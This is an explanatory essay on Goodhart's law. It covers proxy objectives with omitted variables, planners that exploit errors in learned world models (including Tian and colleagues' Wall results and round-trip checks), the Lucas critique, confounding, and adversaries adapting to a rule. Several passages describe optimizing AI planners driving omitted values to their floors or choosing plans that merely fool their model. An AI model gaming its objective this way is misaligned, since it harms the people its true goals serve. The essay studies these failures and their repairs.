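How far an omitted variable can fall depends on its floor. If a law kept the website's diversity and well-being at 5 or above, optimizing the proxy would lead to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. Any floor above 1 would leave the site better off than at the start. Whether optimizing helps also depends on the starting point. In Neth's example with a floor of zero, the planner ends with a utility of 4.25, which is a gain if it starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, but a loss if it starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6.

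To test how much the omitted variables must matter for the site to end up worse off, let each unit of diversity and well-being be worth w, while each unit of revenue and engagement is still worth 1. The site is then worth 2 + 14w at the start and 14.1 at the end, so it ends up worse off only if w exceeds about 0.87. Below that, the designers still gain from the incomplete proxy, although they would gain more from a complete one.

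Omitting a variable can be harmless even if the variable matters and the planner reduces it to its minimum. In Neth's example, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. The planner spends everything on y, which is the right choice because a unit of y costs the same as a unit of x and is always worth twice as much.

Theorem 2 does not sort these cases well, in Neth's view. It shows that losses would be large if floors were low, but the floors may be high. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions:

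- *Minimal Balance* holds if every affordable state with the highest true utility has some omitted attribute above its floor. Optimizing the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every affordable state that puts it at its floor is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

The website meets Minimal Balance for any w above zero, but it does not meet Actual Balance, even with w at 1. If well-being alone fell to zero, the other three attributes could each be 5.77, for a total of 17.3, which is more than the starting value of 16. Yet optimizing the proxy still lowers the total to 14.1, so Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Comparing the starting value with 14.1, the best value available when *all* the omitted attributes are at their floors, does identify the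 harm in this case.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and there is often some reason for the way things are. This argument favours the default plan where it has worked tolerably well, but is much weaker where things are already bad. For example, a website that started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a utility of 4, would gain 10.1 from the same incomplete proxy.

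These conditions describe where optimization ends but, as Neth stresses, not how soon it gets there. A planner that compares only a few rankings might stop near the top of the curve. The theorems also do not estimate how often real plans meet the conditions, so they show that an omission can ruin a plan, not that it usually does.

### Modest targets and cautious planners

Russell's argument seems to depend on the planner being told to maximize or minimize a quantity. It is less obvious that a planner would go to extremes if it were asked only for an ordinary value.

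Suppose the company wants the reservoir's level, h, to stay at 15 metres, and scores a plan by −(h − 15)². The expected score is then

−Var(h) − (E[h] − 15)².

Ordinary releases of water can bring the average level to 15, which makes the second term zero. Rain still moves the level with a standard deviation of half a metre, so the expected score is −0.25. The program can then raise the score only by holding this ordinary level unusually steady, and every reduction in variance raises it further until the variance is zero. It may therefore recommend a second dam upstream, or a ban on pumping by farmers, if its score penalizes neither.

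A program that maximizes its probability of success has the same incentive. If success means staying within one metre of the target, and the level is normally distributed, ordinary releases succeed 95.4% of the time. Halving the standard deviation raises this to 99.99%, and the program would choose that gain of 4.6 points regardless of any damage to omitted variables. The company could tell the program to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The program would then have no reason to keep searching after finding such a plan, but it could still choose the second dam, which also meets the threshold.

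Still, a modest target gives the planner less reason to build anything or interfere with farmers. No plan in this example can improve the score by more than 0.25, so even a small penalty for either would outweigh the gain. If the objective had no upper limit, the planner could always find a possible gain large enough to outweigh the penalty.

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a forum essay, objects that extreme values are likely only when the planner knows its environment perfectly. It argues that an uncertain planner would gather information and avoid irreversible steps in case they turned out to harm its goal. One reader replied that the essay had not shown why gathering information would not itself lead to extremes. Another imagined the planner taking much of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope.

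The objection has some force, because a program that thinks cracks in the dam might one day affect the algae has its own reason to keep checking the dam. But this caution protects only what might affect the planner's score, so it would not save the trout. By the essay's own account, the extreme plans will probably come eventually.

### Putting the variable back

If the planner could hold every omitted attribute fixed, the problem would disappear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a suitable proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. How much this helps depends on whether there are unused resources. At (1, 1, 6, 6), the website has a utility of 14 and part of its budget unspent, so it could raise revenue and engagement to 3.74 each and reach 19.5. At (1, 1, 7, 7), it could not improve, because diversity and well-being already use up the rest of the budget. Someone must also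 know which attributes to hold fixed, which is hard when the list of things that matter is long and partly unknown.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person revise the proxy as the world changes. The process converges on the best state if she always gives the robot the attributes where resources currently yield the most and the least utility, and the robot holds the others constant. Neth objects that she would have to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. He suggests the simpler rule of stopping when things get worse. In the table, that means stopping near (5, 5, 5, 5). This rule requires only a sense of whether life on the site is improving, although the harm may appear late or have some other cause.

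Neth offers a way to decide whether measuring the missing variables is worthwhile. The designers should compare the utility they would give up to measure them with the difference between the best attainable utility and the utility that the proxy leads to. For the website this difference is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9, so measurement is worthwhile if they would give up less than 5.9 units of utility.

A planner can include a variable and still give it the wrong weight. Suppose the website's designers add diversity and well-being to the proxy but count them at half their true value. The planner then ends near (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19.0 out of a possible 20. If they count them at a seventh of their true value, it ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), back at a utility of 16. In this example, even a poor estimate of the weights is much better than leaving the variables out.

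With other budgets, modeling errors do more harm. Suppose a planner has ten hours to divide between two jobs, and the true value of each job is the square root of the hours spent on it. The best plan spends five hours on each, for a total value of 4.47. Now suppose the planner's model includes both variables and omits only their diminishing returns, valuing every hour at 1.01 on the first job and 1 on the second. The planner will put all ten hours into the first job, for a true value of 3.16.

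Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result about proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. For any possible state where no attribute can rise unless another falls, some such proxy leads an optimizer to a state that people value no more than that one, even if they value that one very little. In the paper's example, a program runs a restaurant, and some proxies that count both meals served and customer satisfaction would still have it sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on which combinations of attributes are possible, and that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to end up with one.

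## Plans that exploit errors in the model

A model can include every variable that matters and still be wrong about plans unlike any in its data. A planner searching for high scores can arrive at such plans, an effect known as the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

Suppose the water company has records of many copper treatments, with doses between 0 and 1 on some scale, and the true value of a dose d is 8d − 2d². The curve is almost straight within that range, so the best-fitting line, 6d + 0.33, is never wrong by more than 0.33, although the true values run from 0 to 6. The planning program uses the line as its model and considers doses up to 5.

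| Dose | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 30.3 | −10 |

The program chooses a dose of 5, the worst one available, even though its records contain no random error and its model includes the dose. A thousand more treatments in the old range wouldn't help, because they would produce the same line. Any dose between 1 and 3 is at least as good as the highest dose on record, so the harm comes from going all the way to the dose with the highest score, not from leaving the range.

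An engineer could catch this error by noticing that 5 is far outside the records. Such errors are harder to catch when the plan is a long sequence of actions. A plan of 25 moves, each described by two numbers, contains 50 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just three parts gives 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, kinds of plan. Any set of records will lack nearly all of them, even if each move is ordinary on its own.

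*Model exploitation* occurs when a planner chooses a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early example in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained a program to play a video game inside a neural network's imitation of the game, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. The program found a way of moving that kept fireballs from appearing in the imitation, but the trick failed in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the term "model exploitation" to their paper and to a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues, though researchers had described the problem earlier.

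### How the search finds the errors

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that use a *latent* world model. One neural network condenses a camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the actions taken. The goal is also an image. Most of their planners use the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM:

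1. The planner draws 300 random sequences of 25 actions.
2. The model predicts where each sequence leads, with one latent state for every five actions.
3. The planner gives each sequence a *predicted cost*, which is lower the closer the predicted future comes to the goal.
4. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to them.
5. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of that distribution as its plan.

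The planner ranks sequences by predicted cost because it has no access to the true cost. A sequence can be among the best 30 because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost, and such underestimates account for more of the selections as the search goes on. Suppose that in an early round the true costs have a standard deviation of 3 and the model's errors have one of 1. By the shrinkage formula for noisy scores, 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of a difference in predicted cost reflects a difference in true cost on average. Later, the remaining sequences are all fairly good, so their true costs vary less. If the standard deviation of the true costs falls to 1 and that of the errors stays the same, the share drops to half. Tian and colleagues measured this share on one task by executing 50 candidates from a round. It was 85% in round 10 and 44% in round 20.

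The search can also do worse than a single choice from a fixed list. The best of 9,000 independent estimates would typically contain an error of at most about 3.8 standard deviations. But CEM draws each round's candidates from around the previous round's winners, so if those winners scored well because of an error, some of the next candidates may exploit it further.

Other planners use gradients, changing the actions step by step in whichever direction lowers the predicted cost fastest. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of a plan a as its true cost minus the model's optimism ε(a). The direction of each step is then

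−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a).

The first term improves the plan, and the second makes the model's estimate of it more optimistic. Near a plan that is already good, the first term is small, but the second may still be large.

They tested this at 720 moments in a simulated maze, where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal. At each moment, they executed the planner's plans after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps, resetting the simulator to the same state before each run. The robot's actual distance from the goal, measured between latent states, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between the predicted and actual distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

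### When a longer search makes the plan worse

The extra search was mostly wasted in the maze, but Tian and colleagues found a task where it made the plans worse. In this task, called Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. They ran CEM on 148 pairs of starting points and goals, using the publicly released world model DINO-WM, and executed the plan after every round of the search. As the search continued, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. The plan reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

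The declines were smaller with a second released model, LeWM, on 200 problems per task. Success fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

To compare planners, Tian and colleagues take the problems that the plan solved after at least one round and calculate the share that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point, but its final plans failed 64 of them, or 52%. They calculate this share for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, including a third world model and a second planner called MPPI, which gives more weight to sequences with better scores. In seven combinations, the share was between 14% and 68%.

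This measure overstates how much a planner could gain by stopping earlier. It counts a problem as solved even if the plan succeeded after only one of the thirty rounds, and nobody could have known to stop there. On Cube, the final plans failed on 16% of the problems counted as solved, but stopping every search at the single best round would have raised success by only four percentage points. On Wall, it would have raised success by 17 points.

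Wall also had an unusual fault. In the released data, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position, and the planner exploited this with actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. The most dramatic result therefore comes from a mistake in the data. The model's error on its validation data had looked normal, so the usual check did not reveal the fault before planning.

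### Whether the model can recognise its own bad plans

A planner that could tell which of its plans were bad would not need a better model. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round, where each later plan either still worked or failed. For each score, they report the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspect than a random working one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

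The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest state in the training data scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty measures scored 0.56 and 0.63. The planner had searched for actions whose predicted outcome looked like the goal, so the predicted outcome looked normal whether or not the plan worked. Scores based on the actions themselves were slightly better on Wall, reaching 0.63, because many failing plans there used unusually large actions. On Cube, only 3% of actions were outside the range of the data, and the action-based scores reached at most 0.56.

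Confidence within the model was thus almost useless for judging these plans, but the same kind of model can be informative about plans that nobody has optimized against it. At 300 moments in the maze, Liu and colleagues executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the results with the model's ranking.

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation with real outcomes | How often the model picked the best | Average optimism |
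|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient searches | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 |
| A network trained to propose plans for a given goal | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 |

Guessing would pick the best of eight 12.5% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because the long searches all end in plans of similar quality, which are hard for any model to rank. That would not explain why the model overestimated those plans by about nine times as much as it overestimated recorded actions.

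Liu and colleagues built a planner on this finding. A network proposes plans like those in the data, and the world model ranks them. The planner takes few or no gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the proposal. Across three separately trained world models, the original gradient planner reached the goal in 67.6% of episodes. Ranking proposals without gradient steps reached it in 78.7%, and adding five steps raised this to 89.1% with about a twenty-sixth of the original planner's computation. In a test on one of the models, two gradient steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, while twenty raised it to 90.7%.

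### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues also repaired their planners with what they call a round-trip check. The world model predicts states from actions, and they trained a small second network to estimate the actions from two successive states. If the estimate differs from the actions in the plan, the plan and its predicted outcome are inconsistent.

Different sequences of actions can lead from one state to the same later state. An agent that moves two steps east and one north ends up in the same place if it goes north first. The world models here predict one state per five actions, so the check estimates the sum of the five rather than each one. On TwoRoom, the network that estimated these sums explained 96% of their variation, while a network that estimated the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

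The planner adds the mismatch r, multiplied by a weight λ, to the predicted cost and minimizes the total. Suppose a working plan has a predicted cost of 1.0 and a mismatch of 0.1, and a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.4 and a mismatch of 0.5. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.1 and 0.9, so the planner still picks the failing plan. With λ = 2, they are 1.2 and 1.4, so it picks the working one. The check works when λ times the difference in mismatch exceeds the failing plan's advantage in predicted cost. It can help without reliably identifying failing plans, as long as it makes them less attractive on average.

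The table gives results for all thirteen combinations. (For MPPI, the share of lost problems refers to its average plan and the success rates to a plan it sampled.)

| World model, task and planner | Solved at some point | Lost by the end | Final success | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 122 | 64 (52%) | 0.39 | 0.76 |
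| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 137 | 64 (47%) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 110 | 35 (32%) | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 151 | 25 (17%) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 152 | 25 (16%) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 104 | 15 (14%) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, PushT, CEM | 178 | 15 (8%) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 165 | 12 (7%) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 185 | 13 (7%) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
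| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 48 | 3 (6%) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 46 | 0 (0%) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 50 | 0 (0%) | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check raised success in all seven combinations that had lost many problems, and the increase was statistically significant in five. It added 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time in the two timed cases. The gain in success was small on Reacher, where the actions are forces on a robot's joints and their sum is less informative about the movement. In the other six combinations, success rose in one, though not significantly, and fell in five. Tian and colleagues therefore advise against adding the check to planners that lose few problems, and suggest first measuring the share of lost problems on about 50 test problems.

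Many planners carry out part of a plan, observe the result and search again, which also limits the damage from model errors. The standard procedure for Wall does this, and it stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans deteriorate. CEM solved 54% of problems with its first plan and 88% by its second under this procedure. With the check, it solved 66% and then 89%, so a second attempt removed nearly all of the check's advantage. On Cube the advantage remained, with 81% success with the check and 70% without it. Searching again doesn't help if the first plan has already done irreversible harm, such as poisoning a reservoir.

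### Reversed rankings

These experiments show that particular searches exploited particular models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether any imperfect model could be safe from exploitation. It compares *policies*, which are rules that give an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average in the real world, with later rewards counting for less, and let Ĵ(π) be the total that the model predicts. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

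J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The definition concerns only the order of the policies, so a model that overstates them all equally is not exploitable.

The main theorem shows that when the planner can vary a policy's probabilities continuously, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in their real order, or all the policies have the same predicted value or the same real value. We can picture the policies as points on a map, with real value and predicted value as two landscapes over it. If the two slopes at some point differ in direction, some path goes uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other, and two points on that path are a pair of policies with reversed ranks. If the slopes point the same way everywhere, the paper proves that the two landscapes rank every pair of points alike.

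Limiting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem holds for them too. But the result is weaker than it sounds. Any model that fails to rank all policies correctly gets some comparison wrong, and the theorem adds that at least one of these errors must reverse the order of two policies rather than involve a tie. It does not limit how small the reversals may be, so a model would count as exploitable if its only mistake were to reverse two policies worth 10.000 and 9.999. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

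The theorem also does not cover a planner that chooses from a finite list of policies. One of the paper's examples has three policies. The first earns a reward at every step, the second never earns one, and the third falls somewhere in between. Every model of how the states change ranks these three correctly, so an error in that model could not mislead the planner.

To exclude trivial reversals, the paper defines a model as *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π performs better by more than a tolerance ε in reality, but π′ performs better by more than ε in the model. The paper then calculates how far ahead a planner can look without risking such a reversal.

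Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), which is the most that a policy can earn in total. Let δ be the model's largest error about any single step, meaning the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of next states, for any state and action. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon is at most

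H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. A policy can earn at most 11 over that horizon, so a tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the maximum.

An example from the paper shows that the limit cannot be higher in general. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing after it breaks. One setting is safe, and the other breaks the machine with probability 0.01 at each step. With an effective horizon of 11, always using the safe setting is worth 11, and always using the risky one is worth 11/1.1 = 10. If the model swaps the two settings, both gaps are exactly 1. Any longer horizon would make them larger.

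Doubling the safe planning horizon requires a model about four times as accurate. With ε still at 1, the safe horizon is 6 steps when δ is 0.04, 11 when δ is 0.01, and 21 when δ is 0.0025.

The formula is hard to apply to a learned model because δ is the worst-case error, not the average. A model might be almost perfect on its data but completely wrong about one untried action in one state. Then δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 2 steps, even if no sensible plan would reach that state. The theorems also assume a finite number of states, which the latent models in the experiments don't have. The theorems show that a model's errors can mislead a planner over long horizons, but experiments are needed to find out whether a search will find the reversed pair.

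### Searches that did little harm

Six of the thirteen combinations that Tian and colleagues tested lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved, and two lost none. All three world models appear among these six, so a model that misleads a planner on one task can still work well on another. DINO-WM, for example, lost half of the solved problems on Wall with CEM but none of the 46 on PushT, where the planner must push a T-shaped block into position.

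Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested whether gradient search exploits a model more than random sampling does. In his two tasks, a simulated robot must reach a series of goals without touching hazards, and the model learns only from recorded data. His gradient planner started with a plan found by sampling and repeatedly improved it. He compared it with the sampling planners CEM and MPPI, which took about as long to run when given 128 times as many samples as the gradient planner used for its starting plan.

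Every planner predicted more reward than it received, by 2.05 to 2.19 units when planning 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30. The gradient planner's overprediction was within the sampling planners' range at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30. Younger found no evidence that the gradient planner exploited the model more than the sampling planners did.

His result depends on where the search starts. When the gradient planner started from its own previous plan instead of a sampled one, it was the most optimistic planner at 20 and 30 steps. In the main comparison, it also hit a hazard in 58% of episodes, compared with 21% with a sampled start. That fits what Liu and colleagues found in the maze, where short searches near a plausible plan helped and long ones from random starting points did not. The evidence is limited to two tasks, with one trained model per setting and 30 episodes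 per configuration.

A planner can also be no more optimistic than sampling and still be inaccurate. But Younger attributes the shared optimism of about 2 units to his method of training the model to value the situation at the end of a plan, which favours the better outcomes in the data. Such an error affects most plans similarly, so it should have little effect on the planner's choice.

His model also gave useful warnings, unlike the scores on Wall and Cube. It estimated the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planners required each plan to keep a safety margin. When a plan met this requirement and the margin was at least 0.1 metres, about 4 steps in 10,000 were soon followed by a collision with a hazard. When the planner could not find a plan that met the requirement, about 3 steps in 100 were. For each planner, between 93% and 98% of collisions followed a failed search of this kind.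 The bad plans on Wall gave no such warning because they had satisfied the model very well.

### Comparing the repairs

The simplest repair is to restrict the search. On Wall, limiting every action to the range of the data raised CEM's success from 39% to 52%, and stopping the search early raised it to 56%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. Limiting the actions lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom, and it still allows ordinary actions in combinations that the model mispredicts. Searching harder did not solve the problem either. Success on Wall was 45% with three times as many candidates per round and 28% with twice as many rounds.

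An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately on the same data. The planner penalizes plans on which their predictions disagree, since at least some of them must be wrong. With five models, this raised success on Wall to 61%. An ensemble can't reveal errors that all its models share, and all five had learned from the same faulty positions. The round-trip check needs only one world model, but it too can miss an error if the plan and the predicted states are consistent with each other and both wrong.

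Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, compared several repairs on tasks that included kicking a ball and pushing blocks with a robot arm. They measured *regret*, the value lost by not taking the best action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. In the recorded data, the robot usually took a default action that was often wrong for the test scenes. With 5% of the recordings showing other actions, the results were:

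| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training and planning | 0.26 |
| Penalty for uncertain predictions | 0.28 |
| Ensemble of ten models, scoring actions by a lower bound | 0.24 |
| Returning to the recorded behaviour where data are scarce | 0.57 |
| Certificate, with the repairs it recommends | 0.18 |

The penalty for uncertainty did not help here, but the ordinary planner already favoured actions that were common in the data. Kim and colleagues point out that a model can be confident far from its data, and such a penalty then misses the error. Returning to the recorded behaviour did worst because that behaviour was nearly as bad as choosing at random, with a regret of 0.96. A planner that stays near the data can do no better than the best plans in the data. Staying near the data worked in the maze because the proposal network had learned which recorded actions led to which goals.

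The last row refers to a *certificate*, a test of whether the data support the planner's choice. For each alternative action b, the test subtracts an allowance for error from the amount by which the model rates the planner's choice above b. The allowance is the model's estimated error multiplied by √(1/p + 1/q), where p and q are the probabilities of the chosen action and b in the recordings. This factor grows as either action becomes rarer in the recordings.

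Suppose the model predicts a gain of 0.3 over the alternative, and its estimated error is 0.1. If each action appears in half the recordings, the allowance is 0.1 × √4 = 0.2, which leaves 0.1, so the choice passes. If the chosen action appears in only 1% of the recordings, the allowance is 0.1 × √102 = 1.01, which exceeds the same predicted gain of 0.3, so the choice fails.

In a simulated block-pushing task, decisions that passed the test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for those that failed. Only 22% of decisions passed, and only 4% passed when very few recordings showed anything but the default action. A planner that acted only on decisions that passed would therefore usually need a fallback. Kim and colleagues use failed tests to decide where to collect new data. In the same task, 300 new recordings of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29.

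They also found that the benefit of a longer search depends on how many recordings of the needed actions the data contains. With some recordings, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the ordinary model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. With almost none, the longer search didn't reduce regret, which went from 0.75 to 0.77.

The certificate relies on an estimate of the model's error from held-out recordings. If those recordings contained a fault like the one in the Wall data, the estimate could be too low, and a bad plan might pass.

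## Relations that change when a planner acts on them

Held-out data can reveal an error only if the error already existed when the data was collected. Some models have no such error while the planner only observes, but fail when its action changes the relation they describe.

Goodhart's law comes from a case of this kind. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England, Goodhart among them, fitted equations that predicted how much money people and firms would hold. Hacche recounts in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* that one of these economists concluded such equations explained the past well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". With a reliable equation, the Bank could work out which interest rate would bring the stock of money to the level it wanted.

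In 1971 the British authorities adopted an approach that relied on interest rates and encouraged the banks, which had run a cartel, to compete. Goodhart called the results "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, a reprint of his 1975 paper). In *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), he judged the control of credit notably less successful than the encouragement of competition. At the end of 1973 the authorities partly returned to direct controls with a scheme called the "corset", which lasted until June 1980.

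A simplified example shows how competition could make such an equation fail. Suppose people hold deposits of 100 − 5(r − d), where r is the interest rate on other assets and d is the rate that banks pay on deposits. While a cartel keeps d at 2%, the data follow the line 110 − 5r. A planner who wants to cut deposits from 85 to 75 therefore raises r from 5% to 7%. But if the policy also frees the banks to compete for deposits, they may raise d by two points as well, which would leave deposits at 85. The planner's equation has no term for d, so it is reliable only while d stays at 2%.

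The actual history is more complicated, because several things changed in Britain at once. A government can also miss a target because it chose the wrong measure. *The 1981 Budget* argues that a later British government targeted the wrong measure of money.

### Expectations as part of the system

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why such relations shift. An economic model summarizes the decisions of many people, and those decisions depend on what they expect. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore their decisions, so the old model no longer fits. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

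Lucas argued that the forecasting success of the models of his day provided no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. Forecasters often refitted their equations and corrected them for recent errors, which kept the next few forecasts accurate even as the underlying relations drifted.

His best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. In the data, years of high inflation tended to be years of low unemployment, and many economists inferred that a government could buy permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas described an economy in which this pattern appears but the purchase is impossible. Each seller sees the price of his own goods, but not the general level of prices. If his price rises, demand for his goods may have risen, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may be rising, which is not. Since he can't tell which, he responds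 partway:

output above normal = θβ · (actual price level − expected price level), with θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here β is how strongly sellers respond to a real change in their relative price, τ² is the variance of relative prices across markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.

Suppose that β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so θ is one half. Inflation has averaged 2% for decades, and people expect 2%. In years when it reaches 4%, output is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1% above normal and unemployment is low. An economist who fits a line to these years will find a stable trade-off and predict that 6% inflation would keep output 2% above normal. The prediction holds in the first year because people still expect 2%, so an evaluation after that year would confirm the model. Once people expect 6%, output is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0% above normal, and the country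 has higher inflation without higher output.

Making policy unpredictable doesn't restore the old trade-off either. If erratic policy makes σ² four times as large as τ², θ falls to one fifth, because sellers learn that a higher price usually reflects general inflation.

The critique also applies when a policy has a larger effect than predicted. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard method assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit absent for five years on average and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect the standard method implied, though he thought that treating delays more realistically would lower that figure.

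These numbers come from Lucas's models, not from observed responses, and his argument does not establish how large the shifts are in practice. Keynesian economists questioned whether such shifts explained much of the rise in inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. Lucas accepted that the problem mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting.

### An omitted common cause

A relation can also mislead a planner when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a country has 200 districts, half of them prosperous. A job-training programme runs in 80% of the prosperous districts and 20% of the others. Employment rises in 90% of the prosperous districts and 30% of the others, whether or not they have the programme.

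| Districts | With the programme | Successes | Without it | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prosperous | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| 100 others | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All 200 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 42 |

A planner whose data omit prosperity sees 78% success with the programme and 42% without it. It recommends a national rollout and expects 78% success. The country gets 60%, the same as before the rollout and the same as it would get with no programme anywhere. Prosperity is a *confounder*, a common cause of having the programme and of succeeding.

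The planner's 78% is the correct chance of success for a district if all we know is that it already has the programme. Of such districts, 80% are prosperous, so the chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If the planner puts the programme in every district, only half of the districts with it are prosperous, and the chance is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. Statisticians write the first quantity as P(success | programme) and the second as P(success | do(programme)), where "do" means that somebody sets the variable from outside. This difference is why Manheim and Garrabrant don't count an ignored common cause as a causal Goodhart effect if the planner merely selects among existing cases.

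Neither search nor random error is involved here, and data from a million more districts would only confirm the 78%. The false effect equals the effect of prosperity on success multiplied by the difference between the two groups' shares of prosperous districts: 60 points × (0.8 − 0.2) = 36 points. If either factor is zero, the omission is harmless. A planner can also use this formula to bound how much of an apparent effect a confounder could explain. If it has good reason to think that no omitted yes-or-no trait of districts changes success by more than 30 points, it can conclude that at least 6 of the 36 points come from the programme.

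Confounding can also hide a benefit. Suppose the programme adds 10 percentage points to the success rate in every district, but the government sends it mainly to struggling districts, so it runs in 80% of those and 20% of the prosperous ones. The success rate is then 52% with the programme and 78% without it, so the planner would scrap a programme that works.

### Adaptation and opposition

A planner's action can break a real relation, whereas confounding misleads the planner about a relation that its action doesn't change. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways this happens, depending on where the planner intervenes. It can act on a common cause of the measure and the goal, as when a teacher drills pupils in test-taking, which raises their scores on two tests and weakens the correlation between them. It can act on a link between the goal and the measure, as when a water company filters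 the water around its sensor. Or it can change the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. The outcome may be no worse than before, but the measure becomes a poorer guide to further action.

In these cases, the planner may understand the original relation perfectly. The sellers in Lucas's economy add a difficulty because they adjust to the policy even though they don't oppose it. They would respond the same way if inflation had risen by accident.

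Opponents look for the places where the planner's model is wrong. Suppose a customs office receives 1,000 parcels a day, 100 of them heavy, and that 30 of the heavy parcels and 10 of the light ones contain contraband. The office catches 75% of the contraband by opening every heavy parcel. When smugglers learn the rule, they switch to light parcels and the office catches nothing. Opening 100 parcels at random would catch only 10% on average, but smugglers couldn't lower that rate by changing the weight of their parcels.

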